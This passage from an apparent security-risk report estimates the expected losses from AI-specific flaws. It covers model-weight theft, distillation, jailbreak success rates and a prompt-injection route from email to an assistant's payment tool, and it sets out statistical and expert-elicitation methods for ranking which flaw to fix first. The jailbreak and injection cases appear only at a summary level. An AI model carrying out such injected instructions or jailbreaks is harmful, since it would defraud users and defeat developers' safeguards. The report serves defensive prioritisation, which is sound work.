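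*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from the first half of 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop state attackers. It credits Anthropic with some measures that come close to SL4, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave the network. These are an outsider's judgments, based largely on what the companies publish about themselves.

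The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no theft from a leading developer appears to have come to light since. The lack of known cases only loosely limits how likely theft is, especially since some thefts may have stayed secret. However, RAND cites leaks of model weights from Meta and Mistral, and counts at least one as an irreversible leak of a leading model.

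The closest case in 2026 involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a breach in early October affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers. That breach used stolen credentials. Later that month, attackers got into the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

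A thief who gets access to a model but not its weights gains much less, as an incident at Anthropic shows. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model, but Anthropic could still cut off the group's access.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Stolen weights lose some of their value when anyone can download an equally capable model for free. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are catching up with closed ones. Chinese companies in particular have embraced them, and researchers told CBS News that this is closing the gap with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open-weight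 model about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap for hacking ability.

Suppose criminals could do $100 million more damage a month with a stolen model than with the best open-weight model. The extra damage would total $300 million if open-weight models caught up after three months, and $700 million if they took seven. Hacking ability is a better measure of this lag than general test performance, because a model can match the leaders on most tests and still lag at the task that does the harm.

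There are several reasons why the loss could be larger than this:

- A thief might take a model that the developer has not released yet. If it were stolen three months before release, the lead would be six to ten months.
- A few months might be enough to carry out one catastrophic attack, such as the release of an engineered virus. The loss would then be permanent, however quickly the weights became obsolete.
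- A rival developer could use the stolen model to speed up its own research, and would keep that progress after the model was out of date.
- An attacker who keeps a path open can steal each new model in turn, so the attacker's lead never runs out.

A competent rival may also get much of the benefit without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six Chinese firms had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND included distillation among its 38 attacks in 2024. At the time, its experts gave even a top-priority state operation only a 40–60% chance of success, but RAND cautioned that this could change very rapidly.

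Rivals can also learn how a developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some techniques in a brief conversation. It identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak and proposes another five security levels to protect it. If distillation or leaked techniques would soon give a rival a similar model, better protection for the weights prevents less loss. This applies less to criminals, because few of them could train a leading model even with the right techniques.

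The potential harm to national security from stolen weights has become harder to dismiss since 2024. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, told VentureBeat that models could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years, according to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

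If the same attacker would use any of several paths to the same weights, the loss is the same for each. A developer can then choose which paths to fix without estimating that loss, by comparing how likely each path is to lead to theft and how much it costs to fix. The size of the loss matters when the developer decides how much to spend on protecting weights rather than fixing other flaws, and which models to protect most. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security for internal models that pose more risk than the developer's best public model. These include versions without safeguards, which staff use for testing and which a thief could misuse immediately.

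## Estimating expected loss when exploits are few

A developer with no record of attacks on a flaw can still estimate its expected loss. It can calculate how common successful attacks could be and still have gone unseen, use evidence from similar flaws, or ask experts. The first method requires only a count of attempts or years without a success, and the others require progressively more information.

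### What zero incidents can show

Suppose a team tries to exploit a flaw *n* times and never succeeds. If each attempt has a chance *p* of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this less than 5%. For small values of *p*, the upper limit is about:

3 ÷ *n*

If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 1%. A team would need 3,000 failed attempts to show that it is below 0.1%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in 1,000 random tries, so the success rate for such tries is probably below 0.3%. This is little evidence of how often an expert who chooses each attempt carefully would succeed.

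For weight theft, each trial is one developer operating for a year. If ten leading developers have each gone three years without a known theft, that makes 30 developer-years, and the upper limit on the chance of theft is about 10% a year for each developer. If a theft would cost $10 billion, each developer's expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to $1 billion a year. If only one theft in three becomes known, the limit rises to about 30%. Another year without a known theft at any of the ten would lower the 10% limit only to 7.5%.

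The limit is an upper bound on the probability, not an estimate of it. A team that used it as an estimate would give a flaw with 10 failed tests a 30% success rate and a flaw with 1,000 failed tests 0.3%, so the least-tested flaws would go to the top of the list.

An upper limit on expected loss is sometimes enough to rank a flaw. If no attack has succeeded in 3,000 varied tests of a prompt-injection route, attackers try it 20 times a year and each success would cost $50,000, its expected loss is probably below $1,000 a year. The team can safely rank it below any flaw with a well-supported estimate above that. The tests must be truly different, though, because 3,000 rewordings of the same ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten tests.

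### Borrowing evidence from similar flaws

A Bayesian estimate combines a few observations of one flaw with what is already known about similar ones. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) provide a rare record of exploit attempts that includes failures. They used the results of automated vulnerability scans to choose ready-made exploits, and only eight of their 1,223 attempts (0.65%) succeeded.

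Suppose a team tests another ready-made exploit 50 times and it works once. The simplest way to use the earlier record is to add some imaginary tries with the same success rate, such as one success in 153 tries:

(1 + 1) ÷ (153 + 50) = 1.0%

The number of imaginary tries determines how much the earlier record counts:

| What the team adds to its own 50 tries | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% |
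| One success in 153 tries | 1.0% |
| All eight successes in 1,223 tries | 0.7% |

How much weight the team should give the earlier record depends on how similar the flaws are. All eight of Holm and Sommestad's successes came from the same exploit module, so the overall rate of 0.65% is far too low for that module and too high for most of the others. When the flaws vary this much, the team should give the earlier record little weight.

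The method is most useful when a flaw has no successes. If the exploit had failed all 50 times, the team's own data would give an estimate of zero, with an upper limit of 6%. Adding one success in 153 tries to that data raises the estimate to 0.5%, which the team can at least use to calculate an expected loss above zero.

A developer could estimate the chance that a new jailbreak will be exploited by checking what share of past ones appeared in its abuse logs within three months. Theft of model weights has no good comparison group. Thefts of source code and other trade secrets are the closest, but those assets attract different attackers and have different defences.

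### Asking experts about each step

Without a comparison group, a team has to rely on expert judgment. Two papers from December 2025, led by the organisation SaferAI, do this systematically. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculate:

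attackers × attempts per attacker a year × chance of success × damage per success

One of the nine is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment. For attacks on smaller companies by groups of about ten skilled criminals who don't use AI, the most likely values were 10 groups, 200 attempts each, a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplying these values gives about $102 million a year worldwide.

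The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, all of which must succeed. They include getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and disrupting the company's work (80%). Experts can judge a single step more easily than a whole attack, but small errors in the same direction compound. If their estimate for every step were 10% below the true probability, the product would be 61% too low.

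To estimate how much AI helps attackers, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had a model that could do every task up to a given difficulty. They combined the answers in a Bayesian network, which represents how each probability depends on others. The chance of each step succeeding depends on the model's ability and on whether the previous step succeeded.

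The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. For every factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers. The ransomware example alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only that one. For the other eight examples, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. The model also repeated the ransomware estimates for comparison.

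Finally, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied them. It did this 100,000 times. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses for the ransomware example:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best in late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
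| Able to do all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected a far larger increase in losses from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps, differing by 6% on average. They disagreed mainly about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

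AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine kinds of attack and reduced it in two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates, and this lowered the average by excluding the largest losses. The reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

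The ranges may still be too narrow. They show uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk when a few extreme losses dominate. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but consider them useful for setting priorities.

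### How accurate security experts have been

In *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues describe an experiment in which they could compare experts' estimates with what happened. Before an international cyber defence exercise, they asked 15 participants how likely an attacker was to take control of a service in each of eight situations. The average answers ranged from 43% to 86%.

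The participants agreed fairly well when the attacker already had user access to the service, with standard deviations of 8 to 15 percentage points. When the attacker lacked that access, the standard deviations were 22 to 30 points. The participants' average confidence stayed between 3.1 and 3.6 out of 5 in all eight situations, so it was a poor indicator of where they disagreed.

Holm, Sommestad and colleagues then compared the estimates with attacks during the exercise. In *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, they concluded that the experts' advice was generally "fairly inaccurate", though giving more weight to those with more expertise would probably improve it.

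The participants' lowest average, 43%, is 66 times the success rate in Holm and Sommestad's later test. The two figures measure different things because the participants imagined attacking a network they knew, while the later test used ready-made exploits without adjusting them. An expert thinking of one kind of attempt can therefore be very wrong about the other. A useful question for experts has to specify the attacker's skill and what counts as an attempt.

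Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Experts get more weight if they are right about as often as they claim and if their ranges are narrow. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* used this method to combine experts' judgments of 24 attack scenarios.

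The evidence that this weighting helps is not fully independent. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens ran 45 experiments comparing it with simpler ways of combining experts' estimates, but they judged the results with the same score that sets the weights.

The test questions can also be too similar. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that if one unexpected event affects many answers, a well-calibrated expert can score poorly. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%.

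A test for AI security experts could easily have this problem. The answers to ten questions about how many flaws of different types attackers exploited in 2026 would all depend partly on how much attackers used AI that year. A better test would mix questions about different years, attackers and products. Murray and colleagues gave all their experts equal weight.

### When a noisy probability still helps

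Ranking flaws by impact times estimated probability can be worse than ranking them by impact alone if the probability estimates are bad enough. The calculation below, which is original to this report, finds how bad they have to be. It assumes at first that the team knows each flaw's impact exactly.

It uses three variances, all of base-10 logarithms, so a standard deviation of 1 means a factor of ten:

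- *S* is how much impact varies between flaws.
- *Q* is how much the true probability varies between flaws.
- *E* is the variance of the error in the estimated probability.

Suppose impact, probability and error are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves. The logarithm of the true expected loss is the sum of the first two, so its variance is *S* + *Q*. The two rankings have these correlations with it:

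impact alone: √(*S* ÷ (*S* + *Q*))

impact × estimate: √((*S* + *Q*) ÷ (*S* + *Q* + *E*))

The second correlation is higher if:

*E* < *Q*(1 + *Q*/*S*)

If *S* and *Q* are both 1, *E* can be as high as 2. Its square root is about 1.4, so the estimates can typically be wrong by a factor of 26 before the team would do better to ignore them. Setting *S* to 1 is realistic, since the incident losses in Cyentia's data have a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude. The value for *Q* is more of a guess.

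A correlation *r* can be converted into the share of pairs of flaws that a ranking puts in the right order, which is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. With *S* and *Q* at 1, the shares are:

| Typical error in the probability | Impact alone | Impact × estimate | Impact × shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Factor of 5 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Factor of 10 | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Factor of 26 | 75% | 75% | 80% |
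| Factor of 100 | 75% | 70% | 78% |

The range in the ransomware example, $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of 5. The simulated experts' estimates would stop helping only if their typical error reached a factor of about 25, which is twice as large on a logarithmic scale.

An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. If experts rate all attacks 50 times too likely, the team would overspend on security as a whole but still put the flaws in the same order. Comparing different kinds of flaw is riskier, because experts might overestimate the chance of weight theft and underestimate the chance of prompt injection.

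Noise in the estimates matters more when the flaws are about equally likely to be exploited. If *Q* is only 0.1 and *S* is still 1, the estimates stop helping once they are typically wrong by a factor of about two, so rough guesses don't help much in choosing among ten similar jailbreaks.

The last column of the table shows how to avoid the penalty for noise. Before multiplying, the team moves the logarithm of each estimate towards the average for that type of flaw, keeping only this fraction of the distance:

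*Q* ÷ (*Q* + *E*)

Suppose a typical flaw has a 1% probability and an expert estimates 10% for one flaw. If *Q* and *E* are equal, the team keeps half the distance between the two on the logarithmic scale and uses 3.2%. As the expert estimates get worse, the fraction the team keeps approaches zero and the ranking becomes a ranking by impact. This method never does worse than ranking by impact alone, provided the team has a good idea of *Q* and *E*. A team that overrates its experts will shrink their estimates too little.

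Uncertainty about impact strengthens the case for including probability. If the error in log impact has variance *I*, and *S* and *Q* are both 1, the limit on *E* rises from 2 to 2 + 3*I*. Errors in impact make both rankings less accurate, but the ranking by impact uses no other information. When estimates of impact and probability are both typically off by a factor of ten, ranking by their product puts 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for impact alone. If experts exaggerate both quantities by the same factor when a flaw is alarming, the figure for the product falls to 70%.

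The limit also depends on how impact and probability are correlated. If log impact and log probability have a correlation of 0.5, the limit on *E* falls from 2 to 1, because impact already indicates probability. If the correlation is −0.5, the limit rises to 3. Comparing everyday flaws with paths to the model weights resembles the second case, because attacks on the weights would be very damaging but perhaps seldom succeed.

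### Ranking a jailbreak, an injection route and a theft path

Suppose a developer is deciding which of three flaws to fix first. One is a class of jailbreaks that helps people commit fraud, another is a route from incoming email to its assistant's payment tool, and the third is a path to its model weights. All the figures are invented. The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and the losses include harm to other people.

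| Flaw | Successful attacks a year | Loss from each |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak class | 300 (100 to 900) | $10,000 ($3,300 to $30,000) |
| Injection route | 1 (0.1 to 10) | $20,000 ($6,700 to $60,000) |
| Theft path | 0.001 (0.0001 to 0.01) | $10 billion ($3.3 billion to $30 billion) |

Multiplying the two columns gives the yearly loss. The combined ranges are narrower than those obtained by multiplying the extremes, because both factors are unlikely to be extreme at once. The last column gives the expected loss, which is the average over each range.

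| Flaw | Middle estimate | 90% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft path | $10 million | $0.8 million to $130 million | $33 million |
| Jailbreak class | $3 million | $0.6 million to $14 million | $4.7 million |
| Injection route | $20,000 | $1,600 to $260,000 | $67,000 |

The injection route ranks last for any figures within the ranges. Ranking by loss per attack would have put it ahead of the jailbreak class, even though that class probably does far more damage in a year.

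The theft path has about a 75% chance of causing a higher yearly loss than the jailbreak class, and its average loss is seven times as high. If attackers wouldn't switch to other flaws, the developer should close the theft path first unless that takes more than seven times as long as fixing the jailbreak class. The injection route could also move up the list if its fix were very quick.

The chance of theft causes more than half of the uncertainty about the top two, so the developer should estimate that first. Suppose the developer could narrow it to within a factor of three. If the chance were about 1% a year, the theft path's range would be $21 million to $470 million, entirely above the jailbreak's range. If it were about 0.01% a year, the jailbreak class would have about an 80% chance of being more costly, and the developer should next check its logs for how much fraud the jailbreaks had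 led to.

To estimate the chance of theft, testers can measure how often an attempt along the path succeeds, but not how often a capable attacker will try. RAND's experts disagreed widely about what states can do, so even a range from one-tenth of the estimate to ten times the estimate may be too narrow.

### The records that are missing

Most public records list successful attacks without the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Murray and colleagues found that attackers rarely reveal failures and that victims can report only the attacks they detect. They also describe reports of incidents involving AI as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis.

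Even a published number of attempts can be misleading. One source in the ransomware example counted 493 million attempts in 2022, which would be about 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people thought to carry out such attacks. The source probably counted every phishing email or scan. The researchers instead counted only attempts to exploit a flaw they assumed the attacker had already found. Their methods gave 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year for a group of ten, and they settled on 200.

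To estimate the expected loss from flaws particular to AI, defenders would need records like these:

- **Jailbreaks:** how many accounts tried each technique, how many the developer stopped in time, and what a sample of the others did with the answers.
- **Prompt injections:** how many hidden instructions agents read, how many of those led to an action, and how many agents were in use.
- **Weight theft:** every intrusion that got partway to the weights, what stopped it, and how many years of operation the record covers.
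- **Expert forecasts:** predictions that experts made before the outcome was known, so that others can check their accuracy.

Records of partial intrusions would be especially valuable because developers could combine them with test results. Suppose several developers recorded 200 intrusions, of which 20 reached the network where the weights were stored and none got any further. From the intrusions alone, the upper limit on the chance of theft would be 3 ÷ 200, or about 1.5% per intrusion. If testers then started from that network and failed in 100 independent attempts to copy the weights, there would be 120 failures at the last step, and its limit would be 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5%. Since one intrusion in ten gets that far, the limit for the whole path would fall to about 0.25%, as long as the testers were as skilled as the attackers.
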